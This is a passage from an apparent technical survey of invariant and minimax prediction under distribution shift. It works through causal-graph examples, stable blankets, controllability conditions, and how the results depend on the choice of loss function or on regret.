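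They conclude that a predictor should learn relations specific to each environment. Their formal argument rests on Proposition 4.2, which equates the information a prediction Ŷ carries about Y with the information the model's features carry about Y within environments, minus whatever the prediction fails to use. This equality does not hold in general. In the example above, with U normal, X carries 0.44 nats of information about Y in the pooled data and 0.35 nats within environments (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A prediction proportional to X keeps all the information in X, so it carries 0.44 nats, but the proposition gives 0.35. The proof needs two inequalities to hold together, and one of them fails here. Using environment-specific information can still be sound advice, as the repaired regression shows, but it does not follow from this identity.

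Reddy and colleagues also trained five methods on tabular datasets, using a grouping of covariates from an earlier benchmark by Nastl and Hardt. All five had higher average accuracy in new environments when they added covariates to those classed as clearly causal. With XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, average accuracy was 69.9% with the clearly causal covariates, 76.7% with the "arguably causal" ones added and 77.0% with all covariates. Adding the remaining covariates helped only two of the five methods, so most of the gain came from covariates that may well be causes.

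These results are consistent with hidden confounding but don't establish it, because mild shifts that leave the useful correlations intact would produce the same pattern. Reddy and colleagues also report that the distribution of Y given X differs between environments in all eight of their datasets, but a change in Y's own mechanism would also cause this. Seven of the eight estimates are too large to be credible, because they are close to 2 and information about a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit.

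### Interventions on the outcome

In the original three-variable example, nothing is hidden. Suppose now that an intervention adds s to the outcome, so that

Y = X1 + ε + s, X2 = Y + η.

Step 1 of the invariance proof fails because the assignment of Y has changed. The parent predictor has error ε + s and risk 1 + s². The combined predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has error (ε + s − η)/2 and risk 0.5 + s²/4. At s² = 4, these risks are 5 and 1.5.

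The instrument reading X2 responds to the change in Y, but X1 does not. Predicting Y by X2 alone gives an error of −η and a risk of 1 for every s. If s is unbounded, this is the minimax choice among linear predictors, because any other weight on X2 leaves a multiple of s in the error. Here the effect of Y plays the role that its parent plays when interventions act on X2.

If interventions of both kinds are unlimited, no predictor has a finite worst-case risk. Adding s to Y and adding s to the instrument reading give the same distribution of X1 and X2, but outcomes that differ by s. By the averaging argument used for the hidden parent, every predictor has a risk of at least 0.5 + s²/4 in one of the two environments.

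If only Y's mechanism changes, unlabelled data can help. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (Du, Xiang and Soloveychik, 2023) identifies the parents of Y in linear models using a different form of invariance, the invariant matching property, which relies on the fact that two conditional means can change together in a stable way. In the example with a constant s, the means of Y and X2 given X1 are both X1 + s in every environment. A forecaster can therefore estimate s as the average of X2 − X1 in the new environment and predict Y by (X1 + X2 + s)/2. With enough data, this restores the training risk of 0.5, provided that the way X2 measures Y has not changed.

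### Invariant sets in graphs with hidden variables

When every variable is observed and no intervention acts on Y, the parents of Y form an invariant set. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) shows that with hidden variables, some graphs have no invariant set even when no intervention acts on Y. Xiang's main results also exclude interventions on any variable that shares a hidden cause with Y, directly or through a chain of variables linked by hidden causes. A weaker condition allows some of these interventions.

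The first example in this section, where H causes both X and Y, is the simplest graph without an invariant set. Kühne and colleagues give the same graph in an appendix. The only candidates are the empty set, which fails because intervening on X changes Y, and {X}, which fails because the link between X and H changes. Special coefficients could, however, make the two effects cancel.

In other graphs, the observed parents of Y are not an invariant set, but another set is. Kühne and colleagues describe a chain in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3 and X3 affects Y, while a hidden variable affects both X2 and Y. Interventions act only on X1. X3 is the only observed parent of Y, but the distribution of Y given X3 can change because X3 depends on both X1 and the hidden variable. Conditioning on X1 as well restores invariance, because the intervention affects the rest of the chain only through X1.

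A graph can also have several invariant sets with no best one. Kühne and colleagues give this example:

Y = ε_Y, X1 = aY + ε1, X2 = δ + ε2, X3 = X2 + ε3.

The interventions change δ. All noise terms are normal with variance 1, and hidden causes give both ε1 and ε2, and ε_Y and ε3, a correlation of 1/2. The sets {X1} and {X2, X3} are both invariant. Predicting from {X1} gives a risk of 1/(1 + a²). Predicting from {X2, X3} gives a risk of 0.75, because X3 − X2 reveals ε3, which carries information about Y. {X1} is therefore better at a = 2, where its risk is 0.2, but worse at a = 1/2, where its risk is 0.8. The graph is the same in both cases, so choosing between the sets requires data.

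Combining the two sets does not solve the problem. With all three covariates, X2 would help to interpret X1, because their noise terms are correlated, but only if the forecaster knew δ. Using X2 only through the difference X3 − X2 avoids the need to know δ. Kühne and colleagues show that the best predictor based on X1 and X3 − X2 has a risk of 3/(3a² + 4) in every environment, which is about 0.19 at a = 2 and 0.63 at a = 1/2. This risk is lower than that of either invariant set for every positive a, even though the predictor uses all three covariates, which together do not form an invariant set.

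## A fixed class of interventions and the choice among invariant sets, 2020–2026

When several sets of covariates are invariant, the 2018 theorem does not help a forecaster choose between them, even if all variables are observed. The theorem holds for every invariant set S, but f_S is minimax only over 𝒫_S, a family of distributions that depends on S.

Suppose the three-variable example has a second instrument, X3:

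X1 ~ N(0, 1)

Y = X1 + ε

X2 = Y + η

X3 = Y + ζ,

where ζ is another independent normal noise term with variance 1. Interventions can act on X1 and X2, but X3 sits in a sealed box that nobody can open. The sets {X1} and {X1, X3} are both invariant. In every environment that can occur, predicting Y by X1 gives a risk of 1, and predicting it by (X1 + X3)/2 gives a risk of 0.5.

By Theorem 4, X1 is minimax over the family for {X1}. That family contains distributions in which the sealed instrument produces noise of any variance, so (X1 + X3)/2 has unlimited worst-case risk there. The predictor (X1 + X3)/2 is minimax over the family for {X1, X3}, where X1 has unlimited worst-case risk because X1 and X3 can be arbitrarily far apart with Y centred halfway between them. Interventions on X1 and X2 cannot produce either kind of distribution.

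Kühne and colleagues object that Theorem 4 does not show which invariant set to use and that it may guard against shifts that cannot occur. A forecaster could compare the two risks and pick {X1, X3}, but Theorem 4 would still not rule out that another function of the three covariates does better under interventions on X1 and X2. To rule that out, one has to fix the class of environments first and compare all functions over that class.

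### The controllability condition

In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) start from a fixed class of environments and do not assume a causal graph. They consider a feature h(X), which can be any function of the covariates, instead of a set of covariates. This helps with photographs of animals, where each covariate is the colour of one pixel and no fixed set of pixels shows the animal. A feature is invariant if the distribution of Y given h(X) is the same in every environment of the class.

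An invariant feature h satisfies their controllability condition if every environment e in the class has a modified version e′, also in the class, such that

1. h(X) has the same distribution in e′ as in e, and
2. in e′, the covariates contain no information about Y beyond h(X).

The conditional mean of Y given h(X) is then minimax. To see why, let f be any predictor. By requirement 2, the risk of f in e′ is at least the risk of this conditional mean in e′. By requirement 1 and invariance, the conditional mean has the same risk in e′ as in e. So for every e, the class contains an environment in which the risk of f is at least the risk of the conditional mean in e.

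Koyama and Yamaguchi state requirement 1 only in the formal version of the theorem, but the result depends on it. The earlier two-environment example with changing noise variance meets requirement 2 but not requirement 1, and its parent predictor is not minimax.

In their example, a program names the animal in a photograph, using the animal's appearance as the feature. For a picture of a dog on grass, e′ is a studio with the same lighting and wind but an empty background. The dog looks the same, and nothing else in the picture helps to identify it. If the class contained only photographs taken in natural habitats, the background would always add information, and the appearance alone would not be optimal. If the class included photographs taken in complete darkness, the appearance would not be invariant.

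Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that the product-density construction behind the 2018 theorem satisfies their controllability condition. The condition is weaker than the construction, because it allows the covariates outside S to stay related to those in S. They call the condition necessary, but prove only that it is sufficient. Fixed shifts of X2 are a counterexample to necessity, because no such shift makes X2 uninformative, yet predicting from X1 is minimax if the shifts can have any size.

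They also give a rule for choosing the feature. Suppose that at least one invariant feature h satisfies the condition, and that every invariant feature is a function of a single invariant feature h0. Then h0 has the highest mutual information with Y among invariant features, and the conditional mean of Y given h0 is minimax. Because h is a function of h0, and h0 cannot add anything to h in the modified environments, the two features give the same predictions there. Both features are invariant, so their predictions also agree in the other environments, at least for values that occur in the modified ones.

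The single feature h0 does not always exist. In the last example of the previous section, {X1} and {X2, X3} were both invariant, but {X1, X2, X3} was not. A feature from which one could compute both invariant sets would determine all three covariates, so it would not be invariant either.

### Stable covariates that raise the worst-case risk

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used the causal graph to choose among invariant sets in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* They divide the covariates into mutable ones, whose mechanisms can change, and stable ones, whose mechanisms cannot. The mechanism of Y is also stable. For any subset of the stable covariates, they define the stable predictor as the mean Y would have, given that subset's values, if someone had set the mutable covariates by hand to their observed values. In the sealed-instrument example, X1 and X2 are mutable and X3 is stable.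 Setting X2 by hand cuts its link with Y, so the stable predictor ignores X2. Setting X1 by hand still affects Y, so the predictor that includes X3 is (X1 + X3)/2.

Liu and colleagues give a graphical condition under which the best stable predictor uses all the stable covariates. The condition is that Y has no arrow into any descendant of its mutable children, except descendants that are themselves mutable children of Y. They prove that the stable predictor then reduces to an ordinary conditional mean, and they rely on the 2018 argument for its optimality. This leaves a gap, because the 2018 construction makes every excluded covariate independent of the rest. Some excluded covariates may be stable, and no environment in the class can make those independent of the rest. The 2026 proof given below closes the gap when the class contains suitable strong interventions.

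When the condition fails, using all the stable covariates can increase worst-case risk. Liu and colleagues argue this with an example in which Y affects a mutable covariate X2, and both affect a stable covariate X1. Their printed parameter values cannot be right, because they give 994 for a quantity that is at most 1. Kühne and colleagues give a valid example with the same graph.

In the example, Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 is a switch. When the switch is on, X1 shows whether Y is at least 0. When it is off, X1 is a fair coin toss. The stable predictor that uses X1 predicts −1 when the switch is on and X1 shows that Y is negative, 1/2 when the switch is on and X1 shows that Y is at least 0, and 0 when the switch is off. The stable predictor without X1 always predicts 0.

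| Switch setting | Risk of the predictor using X1 | Risk of always guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: on with probability 3/4 if Y is −1 or 1, and 1/4 if Y is 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| On only when Y is 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Always off | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the switch is off whenever Y is −1 or 1, so X1 doesn't help in the cases with the largest errors. The switch is on only when Y is 0, and the guess of 1/2 is then wrong. A forecaster who chose by training error would prefer the predictor with the higher worst-case risk. Always guessing 0 is minimax among all functions here, because the covariates carry no information about Y when the switch is permanently off.

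When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues choose a subset by estimating the worst-case risk of each stable predictor. They prove that the worst case occurs when each mutable covariate is a deterministic function of its parents, and they train a neural network to find the function that maximises the risk. Many subsets give the same predictor, so the search can treat them as one.

They applied the method to patients with Alzheimer's disease, predicting a questionnaire score for everyday functioning from brain volumes and a few other covariates. The environments were seven age groups. The graph they learned violated the condition, so they had to search, and grouping equivalent subsets cut the search from about 33.6 million subsets to 25,307 groups. On the three age groups held out from training, the highest mean squared error was 0.89 for the subset they selected, 1.07 for a stable predictor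 chosen by its validation error, and 1.40 for a model with all covariates. The age groups contained between 27 and 240 patients, so the highest error over three of them is a noisy measure, and it may not be close to the worst-case error.

This analysis compares stable predictors only with one another, so it does not show whether some other function of the covariates has a lower worst-case risk than all of them.

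### The stable blanket

Kühne and colleagues study people who change their covariates in response to a predictor. For example, a driver might choose a different car colour if the insurer's formula makes some colours cheaper to insure. The forecaster knows the causal graph and which covariates people can change, so the class of environments is fixed before anyone chooses a set S. No variable is hidden, the graph has no cycles, and no intervention acts on Y.

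Call a child of Y an intervened child if interventions can change its mechanism. The intervened children and all their descendants are the forbidden covariates. The stable blanket, a set that Niklas Pfister and colleagues introduced earlier, consists of

- the parents of Y,
- the children of Y that are not forbidden, and
- the other parents of those children.

The last group helps interpret the children. For example, if a sealed instrument's reading also depends on the temperature, knowing the temperature makes the reading more useful.

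The stable blanket is an invariant set. Given its values, the remaining covariates that are not forbidden contain no further information about Y. Among predictors that do not use forbidden covariates, f_SB, the invariant predictor based on the stable blanket, therefore has the lowest risk in every single environment (Lemma 2). In particular, it never does worse than the parent predictor. In the example with two instruments, the stable blanket depends on what interventions can reach:

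| Covariates that interventions can reach | Stable blanket | Risk of f_SB |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | X1, X2, X3 | 0.33 |
| X1, X2 | X1, X3 | 0.50 |
| X1, X2, X3 | X1 | 1 |

Lemma 2 does not cover predictors that use forbidden covariates. Theorem 5 does, under either of two assumptions about the class.

**A1.** For every environment e in the class, the class also contains an environment e′ in which (i) the covariates in the stable blanket have the same joint distribution as in e, and (ii) Y is independent of the forbidden covariates given all the other covariates.

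**A2.** Every child of Y that is a descendant of an intervened child is itself an intervened child. For every environment e in the class, the class also contains an environment e′ in which independent noise replaces all the intervened children and every other assignment is the same as in e.

Theorem 5 states that if A1 or A2 holds, every measurable function f of all the covariates satisfies

sup R_e(f) ≥ sup R_e(f_SB),

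where both suprema are over the fixed class. Kühne and colleagues assume that the risks are finite.

The proof under A1 has the same outline as the earlier ones. Let f and e be arbitrary, with e′ as in A1. By (ii), the best predictor in e′ from all the covariates needs only those that are not forbidden, and of these it needs only the stable blanket. Hence f_SB is the best predictor in e′, and R_e′(f) ≥ R_e′(f_SB). By (i) and invariance, Y and the stable blanket have the same joint distribution in e′ as in e, so R_e′(f_SB) = R_e(f_SB). The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least R_e(f_SB) for every e.

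A2 implies A1. No member of the stable blanket is downstream of an intervened child, so replacing the intervened children with noise leaves the blanket's distribution unchanged, which gives (i). The replacement also removes every arrow from Y to an intervened child. By the graphical part of A2, Y has no arrows to any other forbidden covariate. The forbidden covariates can then be related to Y only through covariates that are not forbidden, and once those are known, the forbidden ones add no information about Y, which gives (ii).

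A1 amounts to Koyama and Yamaguchi's controllability condition with the stable blanket as the feature. The graphical part of A2 is the condition Liu and colleagues use. When it holds, the stable predictor that uses all the stable covariates equals f_SB. Theorem 5 extends Liu and colleagues' comparison from stable predictors to all measurable functions.

Both assumptions fail if the class contains only shifts of X2, which leave the reading informative. Proposition 6 covers shifts that grow without limit.

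### When interventions can reach every covariate

If interventions can act on every covariate, then every child of Y is an intervened child, so the second and third groups in the stable blanket are empty and the stable blanket is PA(Y). The graphical part of A2 holds automatically, and the only remaining requirement is that for every environment, the class contains a copy in which independent noise replaces all the children of Y. In this case one can prove directly that the parent predictor is optimal.

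1. Take any environment e in the class and any measurable function f of all the covariates. Let e′ be the copy of e in which every child of Y is independent noise.

2. The parents of Y have the same distribution in e′ as in e. The graph has no cycles, so no parent of Y is downstream of a child of Y, and changing the children cannot affect the parents. The assignment of Y is also the same, so the parents and Y have the same joint distribution in both environments. Therefore R_e(f_PA) = R_e′(f_PA).

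3. In e′, no covariate's assignment uses Y. Every covariate is then a function of noise terms other than ε_Y, so ε_Y is independent of all the covariates together. Since Y = f_Y(X_PA, ε_Y), the distribution of Y given all the covariates depends only on the parents. The best predictor in e′ is f_PA, so R_e′(f_PA) ≤ R_e′(f).

4. Combining the two steps gives

 R_e(f_PA) = R_e′(f_PA) ≤ R_e′(f).

For every e, the right-hand side is at most the worst-case risk of f, so the worst-case risk of f_PA is at most that of f.

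In the three-variable example, e′ is the environment in which the instrument is unplugged. Unlike the earlier argument from a single strong intervention, this proof does not require the noise in Y to be additive or to have constant variance.

Only the children of Y have to lose their connection with Y, so interventions on the parents can be strong, weak or absent. But every environment needs its own copy in which the children are disconnected from Y. In the earlier example with changing variance, the third environment was that copy.

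### When a covariate is out of reach

If interventions cannot affect some covariates, the parent predictor can have a higher worst-case risk than necessary. In the example with the sealed instrument, replacing X2 with noise satisfies A2, so (X1 + X3)/2 is minimax among all functions and has half the risk of the parent predictor. But if the graphical part of A2 fails, f_SB can also be far from minimax.

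Example 7 of Kühne and colleagues has the same graph as the example with the switch. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Interventions control X2, another on–off switch, and its setting may depend on Y. X1 measures Y correctly when X2 = 0 and is wrong with probability p < 1/2 when X2 = 1. Interventions cannot change how X1 depends on Y and X2.

X2 is an intervened child of Y and X1 is a descendant of X2, so both are forbidden. Y has no parents, and the stable blanket is empty. The invariant predictor always gives a probability of 1/2, so its Brier risk (the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome) is 0.25.

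A forecaster can do much better by trusting the reading to the extent that the switch allows. The rule is to forecast X1 itself when X2 = 0. When X2 = 1, the forecast is 1 − p if X1 = 1 and p if X1 = 0. With the switch at 0, this rule makes no error. With the switch at 1, the reading is right with probability 1 − p, which costs p², and wrong with probability p, which costs (1 − p)². The expected cost is

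(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The risk is therefore P_e(X2 = 1)·p(1 − p), which is at most p(1 − p) in every environment. At p = 0.1 this bound is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the invariant predictor. The rule is minimax if the class contains the environment in which the switch is always at 1, because no forecast has a risk below p(1 − p) there.

Replacing X2 with noise does not help an opponent, because X1 still depends on Y. If interventions could also reach X1, they could make both covariates independent of Y, and the constant forecast of 1/2 would be minimax.

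In Example 7, the stable predictor that uses X1 is the better rule. In the earlier example with three values of Y, the stable predictor that used X1 had a higher worst-case risk than a constant guess. The two systems have the same graph and the same mutable covariate, so the graph alone does not determine whether to use X1.

For squared error and any graph that violates the graphical part of A2, Kühne and colleagues construct an SCM and a class of environments for which some function has a lower risk than f_SB in every environment (Proposition 14). The class includes the strong interventions that the rest of A2 requires. f_SB can still be optimal in some systems with such a graph. For example, if Y is a fixed function of its parents with no noise, f_SB predicts it perfectly.

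A2 is most plausible when the children of Y do not affect one another. Kühne and colleagues give the example of a health outcome whose children are sensor readings and questionnaires that patients fill in. Manipulating one reading or answer does not change the others.

### Invariant sets and invariant functions

Theorem 5 concerns predictors based on a set of covariates, but an invariant feature can also combine covariates that are not invariant as a set. Kühne and colleagues compare the two approaches in Example 12:

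Y = ε_Y

X1 = δ + Y + ε1

X2 = δ + ε2.

The three noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the shift δ differs between training environments. The stable blanket is empty, so the invariant predictor always predicts 0 and has a risk of 1. But δ cancels in the difference X1 − X2 = Y + ε1 − ε2, so predicting Y by (X1 − X2)/3 gives a risk of 0.67 in every training environment. This predictor also passes other tests of invariance, because the distribution of Y given the prediction and the distribution of the error are the same in every training environment.

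Now add environments in which independent noise with variance 1 replaces X1, while X2 keeps its shift. The prediction no longer has any connection with Y, and its risk is

1 + (2 + δ²)/9.

This is 1.22 when δ is 0 and 12.33 when δ is 10. With these environments in the class, A2 holds and always guessing 0 is minimax.

The function (X1 − X2)/3 relies on the same shift acting on both covariates. If that is certain, and δ can take any value, the function is minimax among all functions. Its risk is always 0.67, and its optimality can be shown by averaging over normally distributed shifts, as for fixed shifts of X2 in the three-variable example. Knowing how interventions act on several covariates together can thus reduce the worst-case risk by a third. Kühne and colleagues accept that functions may be preferable for a known, restricted class of interventions, and cite anchor regression as an example.

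The training data may not reveal how large the class is. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs, taken on grass or in water and signed by one of two photographers. In both training environments, 90% of the animals in water are cats and 90% of those on grass are dogs. The link between signature and animal reverses from one environment to the other, so only the background looks invariant. But in other possible environments, all the cats are on grass and all the dogs are in water, so a rule based on the background is always wrong. Dividing the training photographs into finer groups could reveal the problem, because each training environment mixes two groups that pair animals and backgrounds in opposite ways. The same error can occur with sets of covariates, as when X2 passed the invariance test because the training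 environments differed only in X1.

Even when the class is known, the worst case may not occur. Let δ be −1 in Example 12, and let the class contain only two environments, one where X1 is connected to Y and one where it is replaced by noise. The predictor (X1 − X2)/3 has risks of 0.67 and 1.33 respectively, so always guessing 0 has the lower worst-case risk. But suppose the people who choose the environment want the average forecast as low as possible, as insurance customers would. The average of (X1 − X2)/3 is 0 when X1 is connected and 1/3 when it is noise, so they would leave X1 connected. The forecaster's risk would then be 0.67, compared with 1 for always guessing 0.

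## Which loss functions the result covers

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved their theorem for squared error. Most of the proof carries over unchanged to other losses, such as absolute error and classification error, because only one step depends on the loss.

### The step that uses the loss

Let ℓ(y, a) ≥ 0 be the loss from predicting a when the outcome is y. The proof replaces a distribution Q in the family with a copy P in which X_N is independent of X_S and Y, and this replacement does not involve the loss. Splitting the risk under P by the value of x_N requires only that the loss is never negative. The choice of loss matters in step 5, which requires that no function of X_S has a lower risk than f_S.

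For squared error, f_S is the conditional mean. For another loss, redefine f_S(x_S) as the value of a that minimises

E[ℓ(Y, a) | X_S = x_S].

Any other function g of X_S also predicts a single value at each x_S, so

E[ℓ(Y, g(X_S)) | X_S = x_S] ≥ E[ℓ(Y, f_S(X_S)) | X_S = x_S].

Averaging over X_S gives R_Q(g) ≥ R_Q(f_S), and the rest of the proof is as before. Y has the same distribution given X_S throughout the family, so f_S is the same function under every Q.

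The argument requires a best prediction at each x_S, and these predictions must form a measurable function. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, notes that a best prediction may not exist or be unique, although one usually exists in practice. Having several best predictions is not a problem, because they all have the same expected loss. If there is no best prediction, a measurable rule whose expected loss is within δ of the lowest at every x_S has a worst-case risk within δ of the minimum.

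| Loss | Best prediction given X_S |
|---|---|
| squared error | conditional mean |
| absolute error | conditional median |
| quantile loss at level α | conditional α-quantile |
| 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right one) | most probable class |

The conditional mean can perform poorly under a loss it does not minimise. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a statistician who always forecast the true conditional mean with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Forecasting the conditional median gave an error of 0.86.

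Even with an invariant set, the conditional mean can fail to minimise worst-case risk under absolute error. Let Y = X1 + W − 1, where W has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The conditional mean is X1, and the conditional median is about X1 − 0.31. Under absolute error, predicting the mean gives a risk of 0.74 in every environment, while predicting the median gives 0.69, so the median is the minimax choice.

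Some quantities are not the best prediction under any loss function. Gneiting gives the example of conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of average financial losses in the worst cases. The theorem cannot justify an invariant forecast of such a quantity, because no suitable loss function exists to define the risk.

### Losses that aim at the mean

A loss is strictly consistent for the mean if, for every distribution with a finite mean and finite expected losses, predicting the mean gives a lower expected loss than any other prediction. Proposition 15 of Kühne and colleagues extends the 2018 theorem to all such losses, for both real-valued and binary outcomes. The predictor f_S is still the conditional mean and minimises the worst-case risk among all measurable functions.

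Under mild conditions, these losses all have the form

ℓ(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a),

where φ is a strictly convex function, up to a term that depends only on y. The loss is the gap at y between φ and its tangent at a. Choosing φ(a) = a² gives squared error. For a binary outcome, squared error is called the Brier score, and φ(a) = a·log a + (1 − a)·log(1 − a) gives log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) lists another case, φ(a) = −log a, which econometricians use to score forecasts of variance. The deviances that statisticians use to fit many regression models also have this form, according to *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022).

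If the mean is m, predicting a instead costs an extra ℓ(m, a) on average. Under P, where X_N carries no information about Y, it follows that

R_P(f) = R_P(f_S) + E_P[ℓ(f_S, f)],

provided the risks are finite. For squared error, the last term is the mean square of the departure from f_S, as in the earlier calculations. A forecaster who knows S therefore does not have to choose between these losses, because the same f_S is minimax for all of them.

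### When log loss is infinite

Log loss seems likely to violate the condition in Proposition 15 that the worst-case risk of f_S is finite, because it is infinite when an event with a forecast probability of zero occurs. But for a binary outcome, the exact f_S always satisfies it. If Y = 1 has probability p given X_S, the expected log loss of forecasting p is

−p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p),

which is at most log 2, or about 0.69. If p is zero, the event never occurs and the loss is zero.

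An estimate of f_S lacks this protection. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 when X1 is positive and 0.1 otherwise, but the forecaster uses the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−X1)). If an intervention sets X1 to −100, the forecast is nearly zero but the event still occurs one time in ten, so the expected log loss is about 10, and it grows without limit as X1 falls further. A classification tree that forecasts exactly zero for some group because its training data had no positive cases there can have infinite risk in a single environment. The Brier score never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of such errors.

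### A binary example under three losses

Let X1 be a fair coin. Y equals X1 with probability 0.75, and X2 is a reading of Y that is correct with probability 0.9 in training. Interventions can change X1 and X2, but not how Y depends on X1.

The parent predictor gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.75 if X1 = 1 and 0.25 if X1 = 0. The best predictor in training combines both covariates by Bayes' rule. It gives Y = X2 a probability of 27/28 when X1 and X2 agree and 0.75 when they disagree. Under 0–1 loss, each predictor chooses the class with the higher predicted probability.

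| Loss | Parent predictor, every environment | Combined, training | Combined, X2 a fair coin | Combined, X2 always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Log loss | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.87 |
| 0–1 loss | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The fair coin is the proof's copy P of the training distribution. The combined predictor has a higher risk on P than the parent predictor under all three losses, so it does not contradict the parent predictor's optimality. The combined predictor's worst case in the family is an X2 that is always wrong.

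Small departures from f_S affect the three losses differently. Forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.75 when X1 = 1 raises the Brier risk and the log loss but leaves the 0–1 risk unchanged, because the chosen class is the same. Many probability forecasts are therefore minimax under 0–1 loss once converted into classes.

### How much has to be invariant

The product-density argument doesn't require the full invariance that the theorem assumes. It still works if the distributions in the family share only the conditional mean of Y given X_S. The copy P keeps the joint distribution of X_S and Y, so it has the same conditional mean and also belongs to this larger family. f_S is therefore still minimax for any loss that is strictly consistent for the mean. With squared error, the result is trivial unless the variance of Y is limited. If the variance given X_S can be anything up to 4, for example, f_S has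 a worst-case risk of 4, and no predictor has a lower one.

Similarly, only the conditional median needs to be invariant for absolute error, and only the most probable class for 0–1 loss. For a binary outcome, the mean determines the whole distribution, so if the conditional mean is invariant, the whole conditional distribution is too.

An invariant mean is not enough for a fixed class of interventions. The proof of Theorem 5 moves from an environment e to a different environment e′ and requires f_S to have the same risk in both. Take two environments with the same distribution of X1:

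| | Environment e | Environment e′ |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Y = X1 + 2ε | Y = X1 + ε |
| X2 | equal to Y | X1 plus fresh noise of variance 1 |
| Risk of X1 | 4 | 1 |
| Risk of (X1 + X2)/2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The conditional mean of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, e and e′, and X2 adds no information about Y in e′. But the parent predictor has a worst-case risk of 4, compared with 1.25 for the combined predictor. Full invariance would rule this out, because it requires the variance of Y given X1 to be the same in both environments. For squared error, an invariant conditional mean and variance would be enough to rule it out.

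The general proof also applies when the prediction a is a whole probability distribution, provided that ℓ is non-negative and reporting the true distribution minimises the expected loss. Then f_S is the conditional distribution of Y given X_S, and this entire distribution must be invariant. Research on shifting distributions has mostly concerned point predictions, according to *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025).

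### An unstable feature that passes under 0–1 loss

Requiring less invariance helps the proof, but it makes invariance in the training data weaker evidence. Kühne and colleagues show this in Example 11 for invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. This method searches for a feature of the covariates for which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment.

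Y depends on X1 as in the binary example above. In environment e, X1 equals 1 with probability e/10, and X2 is a reading of Y that is wrong with probability e/10. The training environments are e = 1, 2 and 3, and the test environment is e = 8.

| Environment | Probability of Y = 1 when X2 = 1 | Accuracy of predicting X2 | Accuracy of predicting X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
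| e = 2 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| e = 3 | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| e = 8 (test) | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

In all three training environments, the more probable class is 1 when X2 = 1 and 0 when X2 = 0. Under 0–1 loss, "predict X2" is the optimal rule for this feature in each of them, so X2 passes the invariance test. The rule's average training accuracy is 0.8, so a forecaster would prefer X2 to X1. In the test environment, the more probable class for each value of X2 is reversed, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.2.

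The instability is visible in the table's probabilities before the flip. With the Brier score or log loss, the best forecast given X2 = 1 would change from 0.79 to 0.61 during training, so the method would reject the feature. A forecaster who ultimately cares about classification errors can therefore still test for invariance with a loss aimed at the mean, as Kühne and colleagues suggest.

### Regret instead of risk

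The theorem's proof does not work for regret, which is a predictor's risk minus the lowest achievable risk in the same environment, and so measures only avoidable error. The proof shows that R_P(f) ≥ R_Q(f_S). The lowest achievable risk under P is also R_Q(f_S), because X_N is uninformative there. Subtracting it from both sides shows only that the regret of f is at least zero, which is true of every predictor.

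In the three-variable example, Y = X1 + ε. If the class contains only the training environment and one with the instrument unplugged and noise of variance 3, the lowest achievable risk is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

| Predictor | Risk, training | Risk, unplugged | Regret, training | Regret, unplugged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
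| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The X1 predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, but its largest regret is 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the predictor that gives X2 a small weight. The unplugged environment keeps every predictor's worst-case risk at 1 or above, but the X1 predictor has no regret there. Its regret comes from the training environment, where it leaves out a useful instrument.

Over the whole family in Theorem 4, X1 does minimise the largest regret in this example, but the proof is different. Consider one environment where X2 is almost exactly X1 + ε, and another where it is almost exactly X1 − ε. A forecaster who knew the environment could recover Y almost perfectly in either, so regret is practically equal to risk. But X1 and X2 have the same joint distribution in both, and the two values of Y that fit a given reading lie equally far above and below X1. Any predictor f therefore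 has an average risk over the two environments of

1 + E[(f(X1, X2) − X1)²],

which is at least 1. The largest regret of every predictor is thus at least 1 over the family, and the regret of X1 never exceeds 1. Regret favours the parent predictor here because X2 can be informative in contradictory ways. An environment in which X2 is merely useless does not have this effect.

### When the Brier score and log loss disagree

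The Brier score and log loss lead to the same minimax predictor in Proposition 15, but not in every worst-case problem. Van Ommen (2019), in *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting*, studies how a doctor should diagnose a patient from their medication and symptoms. In the motivating case, the disease is lung cancer, which causes chest pain, and the medication is aspirin, which relieves the pain. Hospitals prescribe aspirin differently, so the link between disease and aspirin can change arbitrarily, but the frequency of the disease and the way pain depends on disease and aspirin stay the same.

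In the numerical example, half the patients have the disease. Patients who have the disease and take aspirin, or who do neither, feel pain half the time. Patients who do only one of the two always feel pain. Only the empty set of covariates is invariant, and its predictor always gives a 0.5 probability of disease. But whatever the hospital's policy, a patient without pain has the disease if and only if they take aspirin, so a better forecast is possible.

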